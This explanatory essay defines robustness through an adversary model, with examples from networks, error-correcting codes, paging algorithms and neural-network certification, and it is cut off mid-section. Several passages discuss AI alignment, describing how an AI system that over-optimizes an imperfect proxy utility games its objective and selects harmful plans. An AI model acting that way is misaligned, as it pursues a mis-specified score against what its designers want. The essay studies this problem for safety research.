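# Robustness as tolerance to errors: the adversary model, what robustness properties measure, and how robustness relates to robust optimization

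## What does it mean to say that a system is robust?

Robustness is the ability of a system to keep working when something goes wrong. Nearly every technical field uses the word. Structural engineers want a building to stay up when one column fails, programmers want software to cope with a user who types a word where a number should go, and biologists ask how an organism keeps its form when its genes mutate. What counts as an error differs from case to case, but the intuitive idea is always tolerance to errors. An error here can be a changed input, a failed part, a false belief or a wrong figure in a table of goals, and the technical term for any of these is a *perturbation*.

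In *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment*, Abram Demski (2017) proposed a way to turn the intuition into a formal property. He imagines an adversary with some power to trip the system up, and a robustness property describes how well the system does against such adversaries. The adversary can be hypothetical; its purpose is to identify the most harmful errors that could occur, whether through malice, carelessness or chance.

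Demski wrote the essay about three months after he began working full-time at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people want them to. Much of MIRI's work, as he described it, was turning fuzzy philosophical problems into hard mathematics. He hoped to add a further step, from the mathematics to machine learning, and thought robustness results were a promising place to look for it. He said that he could easily be wrong and was not speaking for the institute.

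He took the word "robustness" from one of three research areas into which he divided the alignment problem. That area, which he called "robust optimization", starts from the expectation that designers will get an AI system's values somewhat wrong, and it concerns how to build systems that do not go too badly off track when that happens. Robustness, he remarked, is necessary for robust optimization but perhaps not sufficient. (Operations researchers use the same phrase for an older and more exactly defined branch of mathematics.)

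Demski conceded that his notion of robustness was extremely broad. It leaves open how much power the adversary has, what that power extends to, and what counts as doing well. Until someone fills these in, the definition is closer to a template than to a property that a system could have or lack.

### Four blanks to fill in

Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, defined robustness in a single sentence with four terms in square brackets: the system, the property of it that matters, the set of perturbations, and the sense in which the property must be invariant under them. An investigator has to specify all four before a formal treatment can begin. Alderson and Doyle treat fragility as the opposite of robustness, and it needs the same specifications.

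Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues (2024) revise the definition slightly in *Structural robustness and vulnerability of networks*. They replace invariance with insensitivity, which comes in degrees, because hardly any property of a real system stays strictly unchanged when something disturbs it. They also write "model of a system" where Alderson and Doyle wrote "system", because researchers often perturb a model rather than the real system, and the two can behave very differently.

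Their example of an underspecified question is "Are bacteria robust?" To answer it, one would first have to specify the species, the starting population and the environment. Then one would have to choose what the bacteria should keep doing, such as moving, growing, or reproducing at a certain rate. One would also have to choose the perturbations, which might be changes in temperature, pressure or nutrient supply. Finally, one would need a measure of how much the chosen property changes, such as the average or largest drop in growth rate over all the temperatures considered. Different choices can change the answer, since a colony that tolerates ten degrees of warming may starve within a day.

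The study of networks shows what happens without this precision. A network is a set of nodes joined by links, such as power stations joined by cables, people by friendships, or species by the relations between them. Researchers have looked for the structural features that make networks robust and have reported opposite results. Dunne and colleagues studied food webs, in which a link means that one species eats another, and concluded that webs with denser links withstand the loss of species better. Vieira and Almeida-Neto studied mutualistic networks, in which a link means that two species benefit each other, and concluded that denser links make the network less robust. Newman found that networks withstand the removal of nodes better when well-connected nodes tend to link to each other, but Zhou and colleagues found the reverse in networks built in several layers.

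Schwarze and colleagues agree with Alderson and Doyle that such conflicts are largely apparent rather than real, because the investigators filled in the four blanks differently and so measured different things under one name. Both teams in the first pair of studies looked at the loss of species, but a link in a food web represents a quite different dependency from a link in a mutualistic network. This explanation removes the contradiction, but it does not predict whether density will increase or reduce robustness in a third kind of network. Schwarze and colleagues doubt that any structural feature is associated with robustness in all systems, or even in many.

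*Robustness* (Hüser, 2006), an earlier review that ranged from product engineering to ecology and decision aiding, came to much the same view. It found that definitions contradicted one another when applied outside the fields that produced them, and concluded that one must state the system, the property and the uncertainty of interest before speaking of robustness. It also cites a proof by Ho and colleagues that, in optimization problems with finitely many discrete options, no solution is more robust than any other without prior knowledge of the problem. In that setting at least, calling a solution "robust" without qualification does not distinguish it from the others.

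### The adversary's budget and the guaranteed performance

A small example shows how the blanks fit together with Demski's adversary. Six computers can be cabled as a star, where one central machine connects directly to each of the other five, or as a ring, where each machine connects to two neighbours. We measure performance by the size of the largest group of working machines that can still reach one another, a common measure in network studies. When nothing has failed, both designs score 6.

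If an adversary now destroys one machine, the ring scores 5 whichever machine it picks. The star also scores 5 if the adversary picks an outer machine, but only 1 if it picks the centre, because the five remaining machines are then isolated. The ring is therefore the better design against this adversary.

The limit on what the adversary may do, here one machine, is its *budget*. The budget determines the *perturbation set*, which contains every perturbation that the adversary could choose. The performance of the system under the worst member of that set is its *guaranteed performance*. In symbols, if *P* is the perturbation set and *X*(*p*) is the performance after perturbation *p*, then

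guaranteed performance = the minimum of *X*(*p*) over all *p* in *P*.

We can now state a robustness property precisely, for instance "for every *p* in *P*, *X*(*p*) is at least 5". The ring has this property, but the star doesn't. Enlarging *P* can never raise the minimum of *X*(*p*), so a guarantee against a strong adversary also holds against any adversary whose options are a subset of the strong one's.

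Which of the two designs is more robust depends on the adversary's budget. Suppose the owner locks the star's central machine in a vault, and the adversary may now destroy any two machines it can reach. In the star, it can destroy only outer machines, which leaves four computers connected through the centre. In the ring, it can destroy two machines on opposite sides, which splits the remaining four into two pairs. The guaranteed performance is now 4 for the star and 2 for the ring.

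Demski's formulation concerns how well a system performs, whereas the engineers' formulation, used by Alderson and Doyle and later by Schwarze and colleagues, concerns how much performance changes. Six computers with no cables score 1 both before and after the adversary strikes, so losing a machine doesn't change their score, even though they are useless as a network. Schwarze and colleagues keep the two ideas separate but note that some researchers equate robustness with performance after a perturbation. Guaranteed performance fits Demski's formulation because it measures how well a system does under attack, so a system that performs badly from the start scores low even if the attack changes nothing.

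Even a sensible choice of all four specifications establishes robustness only to the perturbations it includes. Alderson and Doyle describe highly organized systems, both living and engineered, as "robust yet fragile", meaning that the arrangements that protect them from one set of perturbations often expose them to another. Their example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which carried a backup flight-control computer. Shortly after launch, a software fault crashed the primary computer. Control passed to the backup, which had crashed moments earlier for the same reason, and the rocket was lost. The faulty code was left over from the Ariane 4 and had no use in that phase of the flight. The backup was a sound defence against hardware failure in one computer, but it gave no protection against a software fault in both, which lay outside the perturbation set it addressed.

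### Fault tolerance, resilience and stability

Robustness overlaps in meaning with fault tolerance, resilience and stability. *Multi-Agent Learning for Resilient Distributed Control Systems* (Zhao, Rieger and Zhu, 2022), a study of industrial control, defines robustness as the ability to withstand a prescribed set of uncertainties or events, which fits the notion of a perturbation set well. It defines fault tolerance as the ability to maintain core functions through failures that the designers anticipated, typically internal ones such as corrosion or a manufacturing flaw. Resilience is the ability to respond to a disruption and recover from it, even when nobody foresaw it. In the study of dynamical systems, stability most commonly means that after a small displacement, the system's state returns over time to where it was.

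Researchers do not use "robustness" and "resilience" consistently, and Schwarze and colleagues grant that no tidy division could agree with all of the literature, but the difference matters in practice. A power grid is robust if blackouts are rare and resilient if they are short. An inspector who checks the grid once a day and almost never finds it down cannot tell whether it is robust or only resilient, because it might never fail or might fail many times a day for a few seconds. Robustness is the more pressing concern for a system whose first serious failure could be irreversible, since the system might not recover.

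### When the error is in the goal

Most of the examples so far involve an error in part of the system or its surroundings, but Demski was concerned with an error in the system's goal. Decision theorists represent a goal by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes or actions. The *true utility* represents what the designer really wants. Designers can seldom write it down, so they give the system an imperfect substitute, called a *proxy utility*. Demski likened his robust optimization to the research agenda *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016). *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* focuses on two main technical obstacles, one of which is how to avoid unintended and undesirable behaviour when the system's objective doesn't perfectly match the designer's intentions.

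A nearly right proxy often fails to give nearly right results. This observation is known as *Goodhart's law*, and it is usually stated as the claim that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe the failure as over-optimization, in which people use a metric that can improve a system, but use it so much that further optimization does no good or does harm. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes the same tendency in AI systems, where optimizing a proxy tends to select degenerate solutions whose proxy reward is far from their true reward.

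Suppose that a system must choose among a thousand plans, and that its proxy scores 999 of them correctly but mistakenly ranks the remaining one, a disaster, first. A system that chose a plan at random would hit the disaster one time in a thousand, while a system that always takes the top-scoring plan will hit it every time. The proxy is equally accurate in both cases, and only how hard the system optimizes differs. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski (2019) makes the general point that proxies that are somewhat but not quite right are not safe to optimize, and that they become less safe as the optimization pressure grows. He described success as an extremely capable AI that one could ask for burritos without it filling the universe with them.

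The four blanks apply here as they did to the bacteria. The system is an agent together with its rule for choosing actions. Performance is true utility, not the proxy score, which can be high even when the outcome is bad. The perturbations are the ways in which the proxy can depart from true utility, and the measure is how well the agent does under the worst of them. Demski gives the adversary a limited amount of power to deceive the agent about its true utility. The adversary can use all of it to make one very bad idea look very good, or spread it out to make many good ideas look slightly worse. The limit is hard to set because a designer who knew exactly where the proxy was wrong would correct it, so any limit on the error has to come from some other source of confidence in the proxy.

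## Why model errors as an adversary rather than as chance?

Engineers often deal with errors by collecting failure rates, fitting a probability distribution to them, and designing for the average case. In an adversary model, an error's likelihood doesn't matter, only whether the adversary's budget allows it. As Demski pointed out, an adversarial assumption is mathematically just a "for all" requirement. For example, a ring of six computers tolerates an adversary who may destroy one machine if the other five stay connected for every choice of machine.

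With *P* and *X*(*p*) as before, count "nothing goes wrong" as one of the perturbations, and let Pr(*p*) be the probability that *p* occurs, so that these probabilities add up to 1. Then

expected performance = the sum of Pr(*p*) × *X*(*p*) over all *p* in *P*,

whereas guaranteed performance is the minimum of *X*(*p*) over the same set.

Computing the expected performance requires a probability for every perturbation, but computing the guaranteed performance only requires knowing which perturbations are in the set.

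A guarantee for every perturbation in *P* also holds for expected performance under every distribution over *P*, because an average can't be lower than the smallest of the numbers averaged. Expected and guaranteed performance are equal if all the probability falls on the worst perturbation. The drawback is that a system chosen for its guaranteed performance may have lower expected performance under the actual distribution than another system.

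### One bit sent five times

Suppose a sensor reports a single bit over an unreliable wire. It sends the bit five times, and the receiver accepts whichever value arrives more often. The receiver accepts the wrong value if three or more copies flip.

If errors are a matter of chance, we might assume that each copy flips with probability 0.1, independently of the others. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, five ways to choose four, and one way to choose all five, so the probability of failure is

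10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856.

If an adversary picks the copies to flip, the result depends only on how many it may flip. It always succeeds with three flips and never with two, because the three correct copies then outvote the two flipped ones.

An engineer can use the probability to forecast about nine wrong bits in every thousand, compared with a hundred if the sensor sent each bit only once. She can also work out whether more copies would be worth the expense. Seven copies would cut the failure probability to about 0.0027, which justifies two extra transmissions only if a wrong bit costs more than about 340 times as much as sending a copy. She can't do this calculation from the adversary's budget, which doesn't specify how often three copies flip.

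The guarantee, on the other hand, doesn't require errors to be independent. Suppose that interference flips exactly two copies in every group of five, with all pairs equally common. The receiver always decodes correctly, even though each copy is wrong 40% of the time. An engineer who measured that rate and assumed independence would predict failure in about 32% of cases. Now suppose that the interference comes in bursts that flip all five copies together one time in ten. Each copy still flips with probability 0.1, as in the original calculation, but decoding fails 10% of the time, nearly twelve times as often as predicted. The guarantee still holds, but it doesn't cover these bursts because they exceed the budget of two flips.

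More sophisticated codes have the same weakness. Guruswami and Smith (2010) point out in *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels* that some codes with nearly ideal performance under independent errors "fail miserably" when errors come in long runs. Codes built for the worst case assume a bound on the number of errors but nothing about their distribution, so they remain reliable on channels whose behaviour is unknown or changes over time.

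### What the adversary can change

An adversary's power depends on the kind of damage it can do as well as the amount. The five-copy scheme survives two flipped copies but four deleted ones, because a deletion leaves a visible gap. Desmedt (2005), in *Robust Operations*, describes the same difference in communication networks. If an adversary destroys *k* nodes, messages still get through if there were *k* + 1 separate routes. If it instead takes control of *k* nodes and alters the messages they forward, the receiver needs 2*k* + 1 separate routes so that the true copies outnumber the false ones.

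It also matters whether the budget applies to each part or to the whole. A message of 1,000 bits takes 5,000 transmissions under the five-copy scheme. An adversary limited to two flips per group of five could flip 2,000 transmissions without changing any decoded bit, but an adversary allowed only three flips in total, placed anywhere, could corrupt a bit by flipping three of its copies.

Sometimes no single number describes the budget well. Desmedt uses what cryptographers call an adversary structure, a list of all the sets of components that the adversary can disable together. Such a list can cover cases where an attacker could destroy several ordinary trucks but only one armoured one, or where a strike at an airline would ground all its flights at once.

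### What the adversary knows

Computer scientists have studied the adversary's knowledge most closely in online algorithms, which must respond to each request before they see the next. In paging, a standard example, a computer has a small fast memory with room for *k* pages of data. Whenever a program requests a page that isn't there, the algorithm has to load it and evict another. Albers (2003), in *Online algorithms*, explains that researchers judge such algorithms by their competitive ratio. This is roughly the number of pages the algorithm loads divided by the number that a planner who knew every request in advance would load, in the worst case over all sequences of requests.

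A deterministic algorithm, which makes no random choices, can't guarantee a ratio below *k*. The adversary knows the algorithm, so it can predict each eviction and request the evicted page next, forcing a load on every request. If only *k* + 1 different pages are in use, the planner needs at most one load in every *k* requests by always evicting the page whose next use is furthest away.

Evicting pages at random makes an algorithm harder to predict, but how much this helps depends on what the adversary can see. *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes three adversaries, all of whom know the algorithm's code. The *oblivious* adversary must fix the whole request sequence before the algorithm starts. The *adaptive online* adversary sees the algorithm's past choices before making each new request, but must serve its own requests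 as it makes them, and the ratio uses its page faults instead of the planner's. The *adaptive offline* adversary also sees the past choices, but may serve its requests at the end, with the fewest page faults possible in hindsight. For a fast memory of 100 pages, the best ratios any algorithm can guarantee against each adversary are as follows.

| Adversary | Sees past random choices? | Serves its own requests | Best guaranteed ratio |
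|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | No | With hindsight | About 5.2 |
| Adaptive online | Yes | Immediately | 100 |
| Adaptive offline | Yes | With hindsight | 100 |

In paging, then, randomness improves the guarantee about twentyfold against an adversary who can't see the random choices, and not at all against one who can. Ben-David and colleagues proved that randomness never helps against the adaptive offline adversary in any problem of this general form. Their proof treats the problem as a game between the adversary and the algorithm. An adversary strategy that beat every deterministic algorithm would also beat every random mixture of them. So if some randomized algorithm achieves a given ratio, the adversary has no such strategy. In a game of this kind one of the two players always has a winning strategy, so the other player must have one, and that strategy is a deterministic algorithm with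 the same ratio.

The choice of adversary can also change which algorithm looks better. Evicting a page completely at random guarantees a ratio of 100 against the adaptive online adversary, but the adaptive offline adversary can raise it to about 519. Evicting the least recently used page, a deterministic rule, guarantees a ratio of 100 against both.

### How much the adversary can compute

Error-correcting codes show the effect of limiting the adversary's computing power. These codes generally need fewer transmissions than repetition does to give the same protection. A code's *rate* is the length of the message divided by the length of the transmitted block, so the five-copy scheme has a rate of one fifth.

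Coding theory has had two models of a noisy channel since its beginnings. In Claude Shannon's model, each bit flips independently with probability *p*, and the best achievable rate is 1 − *H*(*p*), where

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

*H*(*p*) measures how much uncertainty the noise adds to each bit. For *p* = 0.1, the best rate is about 0.53. In Richard Hamming's model, an adversary may flip any fraction *p* of the bits, and Guruswami and Smith note that the best rate is then much lower for every *p* between 0 and one half. When *p* is one quarter or more, the best rate is effectively zero for long blocks, although Shannon's formula still gives about 0.19 at one quarter. One quarter is the limit because any code with a useful rate contains two encoded messages that differ in no more than about half of their positions. The adversary can flip half of the positions where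 they differ, which is at most about a quarter of the block. The resulting block is midway between the two messages, so the receiver can't tell which one the sender meant.

According to *Relaxed Locally Correctable Codes in Computationally Bounded Channels* (2018), Richard Lipton argued in 1994 that many reasonable channels lie between the two extremes, and that one can assume a real adversary has limited computing time. Such an adversary may choose its errors maliciously, but it can't search every possible error pattern for the worst one.

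Micali, Peikert and colleagues (2005), in *Optimal Error Correction Against Computationally Bounded Noise*, used this limit on the adversary's computing power to raise the tolerable error rate from just under one quarter to just under one half. In their scheme, the sender adds a counter and a digital signature to each message before encoding it. The receiver lists the few messages that could have produced the damaged block and discards those without a valid signature. The adversary can't forge a signature but may be able to substitute an old signed message, so the receiver chooses the remaining message with the latest counter. The scheme assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist and that the receiver knows the sender's public key. It also requires the sender to keep a secret key and a counter or clock. Micali and colleagues showed that decoding at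 such high error rates is impossible without both of these, or if the adversary has unlimited computing power.

Limiting the adversary's computing power doesn't always weaken it enough for reliable decoding. Guruswami and Smith studied codes that need no keys or other prior arrangement. They found that once *p* exceeds one quarter, no such code can be reliably decoded to a single message at any useful rate, even against a channel that decides whether to flip each bit by looking only at that bit. For an oblivious channel, which must choose its error pattern before seeing the transmitted block, they constructed efficient codes that come as close as one likes to Shannon's rate. These codes work for every error pattern within the budget, including bursts, if the sender makes some random choices when encoding.

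### Who moves first

Timing matters too. Suppose that a traveller has two roads to choose from and an adversary can block one. If the adversary blocks a road before the traveller sets out, she takes the other. If it may wait until she has committed herself, she never arrives. In symbols, let *X*(*a*, *p*) be the performance when the system chooses action *a* and the adversary chooses perturbation *p*. Then

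adversary first: the minimum over *p* of the maximum over *a* of *X*(*a*, *p*),

system first: the maximum over *a* of the minimum over *p* of *X*(*a*, *p*).

The value on the first line is never smaller than the value on the second, because a system that moves after the adversary can choose its reply to each perturbation, while a system that moves first needs one action that is good enough for all of them.

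Desmedt found this ambiguity in his own definition of a robust travelling salesman problem, in which a salesman must visit every city once within a budget. He had assumed, without saying so, that the airlines announce their strikes before the salesman leaves. If a strike begins during the trip, the salesman may be stuck in a city whose remaining connections all lead to cities he has already visited, even though a different route would have avoided this.

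### When nobody knows the distribution

The most common argument for worst-case reasoning is that nobody knows how likely the various errors are. Ben-David and colleagues describe the analysis of online algorithms as a way to avoid specifying which requests are likely. In paging, for example, programs tend to return to pages they used recently, and a realistic average-case analysis would have to model such patterns. An algorithm that does well on every sequence of requests will do well under any distribution of them.

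Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued against this way of thinking in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*. The algorithm combines yes-or-no predictions from *n* experts, who each start with a weight of 1. It predicts the answer with more total weight behind it, then halves the weight of every expert who was wrong. If the best expert makes *m* mistakes, the algorithm makes at most about 2.41 × (*m* + log₂ *n*) mistakes. A randomized version, which says "yes" with probability equal to the share of the weight behind "yes", has a better bound. With 16 experts, the best of whom makes 20 mistakes, the deterministic version makes at most about 58 mistakes, and the randomized version makes at most about 33 on average.

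Yudkowsky found it suspicious that adding noise should improve predictions. He traced the improvement to the two proofs, which let the adversary anticipate the deterministic predictions but not the random ones. If the adversary knew the random numbers too, the better bound would not hold. Real environments usually can't anticipate an algorithm's predictions, so he predicted that the deterministic version would do better in practice. One commenter simulated experts with independent errors and reported that it did.

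Replying in the comments on *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed that randomness never helps on average once the distribution of inputs is fixed, because at least one deterministic strategy in a random mixture must do as well as the mixture. But he said theorists assume a hostile environment because they don't presume to know the distribution, not because they believe the environment is hostile. Yudkowsky answered that once you know your probability distribution you should work with it. Aaronson called that "an enormous 'once'", because programmers normally have only a vague idea of what a typical input will be.

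Aaronson's example was a string of bits, a quarter of them ones, with all the ones in either the left half or the right half. The task is to find out which half has the ones. For a string of a million bits, a program that inspects positions in a fixed order may have to look at 250,001 of them. A program that inspects positions at random finds a one after about four looks on average, whatever the string. A program that reads from left to right will be slow every time if its files happen to begin with a long run of zeros, even if nobody arranged them to slow it down.

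Yudkowsky and Aaronson hardly disagreed on the mathematics. Yudkowsky is right that worst-case design wastes information when a trustworthy distribution of errors is available, and Aaronson is right that there often isn't one. Averages can also mislead when some process selects among the errors. For example, a system that searches for the plan with the highest proxy score can find the one overrated plan in a thousand.

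### Choosing the class of adversaries

Demski used a similar argument about mistaken goals. A Bayesian designer might assign probabilities to many possible utility functions and choose the action with the highest expected utility. Demski thought that the designer would still have to specify the uncertainty correctly, and that over-optimizing a badly specified distribution seems just as likely to go wrong. *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart*, from the research programme AI Safety Camp, is more favourable to the Bayesian approach in principle. With an ideal distribution of beliefs about the goal, maximizing expected utility would be optimal, because it would already allow for any tendency of the proxy to overestimate. In practice, according to the report, the initial distribution (the *prior*) is difficult to specify and takes a lot of computation to update.

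A commenter on *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* doubted that modeling errors as an adversary helps. The commenter expected that describing an adequate class of adversaries would not be much easier than describing an adequate class of utility functions to be uncertain about. This objection is serious because a class that is too small omits the error that matters, like the burst on the wire. If the class is too large, no guarantee is possible, since an adversary who may flip all five copies, for example, defeats any decoding rule.

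Still, a class usually requires less information than a prior. Five copies can flip in 32 different patterns, so specifying a full distribution over them takes 31 numbers, unless one assumes something like independence. Specifying "at most two flips" takes one number, and the class covers every distribution over the 16 patterns it allows. A cautious designer can also enlarge the class, and any guarantee that still holds will cover all the original errors. A prior can't be enlarged this way, because giving more probability to one error means taking it from something else.

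Control engineers rely on having to specify so little about errors. Majumdar, Render and Tabuada (2011), in *A Theory of Robust Software Synthesis*, consider it an undue burden to make programmers list every possible fault. They assume nothing about a disturbance's nature or origin except that it can push the system at most a distance γ from the state it would otherwise have reached. For the task of reaching a target, their method produces a controller that always brings the system within a distance σγ of the target, where σ depends on the controller. A modest mistake about the class of disturbances therefore weakens the guarantee only modestly. If the true γ is 10% larger than the designer thought, the guaranteed distance is also 10% larger.

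It is also possible to combine the two approaches. If a system never fails within *P*, then

probability of failure ≤ probability that the perturbation lies outside *P*.

The designer then needs to estimate only one probability, and the distribution inside *P* can be anything. Guruswami and Smith define their channels this way, requiring the fraction of errors to stay below *p* with high probability. For the five-copy scheme, the probability of more than two flips is 0.00856 if the errors are independent and 0.1 if they come in the bursts described earlier.

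These replies work best when someone can measure the errors. An engineer can send test bits down a wire and count how many flip, but no comparable test shows how badly a proxy misrepresents what people want. The commenter's objection is therefore strongest in the case Demski cared about most. His claims for the method were modest, and he recommended adversarial assumptions partly as a brainstorming exercise, in which people spend five minutes looking for new places to apply them.

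### Worst cases that hardly ever happen

A guarantee's drawbacks may also outweigh its benefits. Against an adversary who flips a quarter of the bits, long messages can't get through at any useful rate, whereas random noise that flips the same fraction allows a rate of about 0.19. A designer who insists on Hamming's model for a channel with well-understood random noise gives up a working communication line to guard against error patterns that will almost certainly never occur.

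However, it can be hard to judge how rare the worst case is. Another commenter on *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* pointed out that most algorithms are simple, and that the worst input for a simple algorithm is usually simple too. Simple inputs are more common than they would be if all inputs were equally likely. For example, the sorting method quicksort is slow on a tiny share of possible orderings. But in its most basic form, which compares everything with the first item in the list, it is slow on lists that are already sorted, and people often ask computers to sort such lists.

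The choice also depends on the stakes. If a wrong bit changes the colour of one dot in a photograph, nine errors in a thousand may be acceptable, and defending against bursts would be wasteful. If the bit opens a valve in a chemical plant, even a small doubt that errors are independent could justify that defence. Someone who trusted the probabilities could account for the stakes by giving an explosion a very large negative utility, but the answer would then depend on an estimate of a very small probability, which is often the least reliable number in the calculation. Demski left it as a puzzle when one should prefer an average-case argument to a worst-case one, noting that even the standard arguments for maximizing expected utility involve an imagined opponent who exploits anyone who does otherwise.

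## What does a robustness property measure?

After choosing a class of adversaries, a designer still has to decide what number to report. Adversaries usually come in a range of strengths, so she can work out the guaranteed performance at each budget and plot one against the other. If *P*(*b*) is the set of perturbations available to an adversary with budget *b*, the curve is

*G*(*b*) = the minimum of *X*(*p*) over all *p* in *P*(*b*).

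The curve never rises as the budget grows. Many common measures of robustness summarize this curve in different ways, and they can rank the same systems differently.

The table covers the six computers from earlier. It gives the size of the largest group of working machines that can still reach one another after an adversary destroys the machines whose loss does the most harm. The third design, which has a cable between every pair of machines, needs 15 cables, while the ring needs six and the star five.

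| Machines destroyed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ring | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fully cabled | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

### Height at a fixed budget

The simplest measure is the height of the curve at a single budget. The ring and the fully cabled network both score 5 against an adversary who can destroy one machine, so the nine extra cables make no difference by this measure. If the adversary can destroy two machines, the ring scores 2 and the fully cabled network scores 4.

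Researchers who study image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture, report a height of this kind called *adversarial accuracy*, or robust accuracy. It is the share of test pictures a classifier still labels correctly after an adversary has altered each one as harmfully as the budget allows. *Clean accuracy*, the accuracy on unaltered pictures, is the height of the same curve at a budget of zero.

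A height is useful if someone knows the budget, for instance because a regulation states how many failures a system must survive. It does not measure what happens just beyond that budget, where the ring does much worse than the fully cabled network.

### The largest budget before failure

A designer who knows the minimum acceptable performance can instead use the curve to find the largest budget at which the system still meets that requirement. If at least four computers must stay connected, the star tolerates no losses, the ring one, and the fully cabled network two.

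Several fields have their own version of this measure. In statistics, the *breakdown point* of an estimate is the smallest fraction of the data that an adversary must corrupt to push the estimate arbitrarily far from its original value. For an image classifier, a *certified radius* is a distance within which provably no change to a given picture can alter its label. Each picture has its own radius, and the radii are closely related to adversarial accuracy. If we knew the exact distance at which each correctly labelled picture first gets a wrong label, the adversarial accuracy at any budget would be the share of pictures whose distance exceeds that budget.

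Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-gap Decision Theory For Engineering Design*, defines the robustness of a design as the greatest error in the designer's estimates at which the design is still certain to meet its requirement. One of his examples is a beam of fixed weight, held at one end, whose load the designer can only estimate. If *u* is the estimated load, *s* the lowest maximum stress that any shape of beam can achieve under that load, and *c* the highest stress the designer will accept, then his result for the best shape simplifies to

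tolerated error in the load = *u* × (*c*/*s* − 1).

Suppose the estimated load is 100 newtons per metre and the lowest achievable stress is 50 megapascals. A designer who accepts 60 megapascals can tolerate an error of 20 newtons per metre. If she insists on 50, she can tolerate no error.

Ben-Haim concludes that designers have to give up some performance to gain robustness, and that a good design is preferable to the best one. The beam example supports this less strongly than it may seem, because the same tapered shape gives the lowest stress and the greatest robustness at every requirement. The designer can gain robustness by loosening the requirement, without building a worse beam. His example of steering a vibrating system is a better illustration, because a control input that is slightly worse according to the best available model can tolerate quite large errors in that model.

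This approach is attractive partly because the designer doesn't have to say how wrong her estimates might be. But she still measures the error from her estimate. A tolerance of 20 newtons per metre doesn't help if the estimate is off by 50, and she can't tell from the calculation whether it is.

### The slope of the curve

If neither the budget nor the requirement is known, one can report how much performance is lost per unit of error. The fully cabled network loses one point per machine, which is unavoidable because a destroyed machine no longer counts. The ring loses one point for the first machine and three for the second, so its loss can reach an average of two points per machine. The star loses five points for the first machine.

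Majumdar and colleagues mention a measure of this kind for software, from Bloem and colleagues. Roughly, a system is *k-robust* if it makes *k* errors for every error in its environment. If *k* is 2, three wrong sensor readings lead to about six wrong outputs.

For systems with continuous inputs, the usual measure of robustness is the *Lipschitz constant*, the smallest number *K* such that moving the input by any distance *d* changes the output by at most *K* × *d*. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a direct measure of how sensitive a neural network is to perturbations of its input. Given a bound on the constant, computing a certified radius takes only one run of the network.

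The calculation is short. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, consider a network that computes a number *f*(*x*) from a picture *x* and answers "yes" if the number is positive and "no" if it is negative. To change the answer, an adversary has to move *f*(*x*) past zero. If *K* is at least as large as the network's Lipschitz constant, this takes a change to the picture of size at least

|*f*(*x*)| / *K*.

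For example, if *f*(*x*) is 0.6 and *K* is 2, no change smaller than 0.3 can alter the answer.

A good value for *K* is hard to find. A neural network consists of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. The standard bound multiplies the Lipschitz constants of all the layers, and the product can be far too large. Suppose that one layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every distance unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The certified radius would then be a quarter of what it could be. Hu and colleagues avoid much of this overestimation by using layers whose linear steps preserve all distances and so contribute a factor of exactly 1.

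One can also average over the whole curve. Schwarze and colleagues describe an index, due to Schneider and colleagues, that measures the mean loss of performance as the nodes of a network are removed one after another until none remain. This isn't quite an average of *G*(*b*), because each set of nodes the adversary removes must contain the previous set. In the ring, the most harmful pair to destroy is two opposite machines, and the most harmful three are every other machine. Those three never include an opposite pair, so an adversary who has destroyed the worst pair can't go on to destroy the worst three.

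### The gap to a benchmark

Sometimes a poor result is nobody's fault. A farmer whose crop fails in a drought may have done as well as anyone could. *Regret* allows for this by comparing a system's performance with the best that was possible under the same perturbation. With *X*(*a*, *p*) as the performance of action *a* under perturbation *p*, the worst-case regret of *a* is

the maximum over *p* of [the maximum over *a*′ of *X*(*a*′, *p*) − *X*(*a*, *p*)].

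Suppose one crop earns 4 whatever the weather, and another earns 10 in a wet year and 3 in a dry one. The steady crop has the better guaranteed performance, 4 compared with 3. But its worst-case regret is 6, because in a wet year the farmer could have earned 10 by planting the other crop. The other crop's worst-case regret is 1, in a dry year. A farmer who will go bankrupt below 4 should plant the steady crop, but one who can survive a bad year has a good reason to plant the other.

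Regret also differs from the other measures in that *G*(*b*) alone is generally not enough to calculate it. Performance may be lowest under a perturbation where nobody could have done well, while regret is largest under a milder one. In the crop example, earnings are lowest in a dry year, but regret is largest in a wet one.

The competitive ratio used for paging algorithms is similar to regret, but it divides by the benchmark instead of subtracting it. The bounds for the weighted majority algorithm can also be restated as regret bounds. In the earlier example with 16 experts, the deterministic version makes at most about 38 more mistakes than the best expert, and the randomized version makes at most about 13 more on average.

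Such bounds are possible even when the total number of mistakes can't be bounded. If the adversary may choose both the experts' predictions and the right answers, it can make every expert wrong every time, so no algorithm that relies on them can be guaranteed to make few mistakes. The algorithm can still be guaranteed to do not much worse than the best expert, but this guarantee is weak because the best expert may be terrible.

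### The mean and the median

The perturbation set can matter more than the choice of measure. Suppose that someone measures a length nine times and gets

8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12.

The mean is 10. The median, the fifth reading in order of size, is also 10. We can judge how robust each is by how far an adversary can move it.

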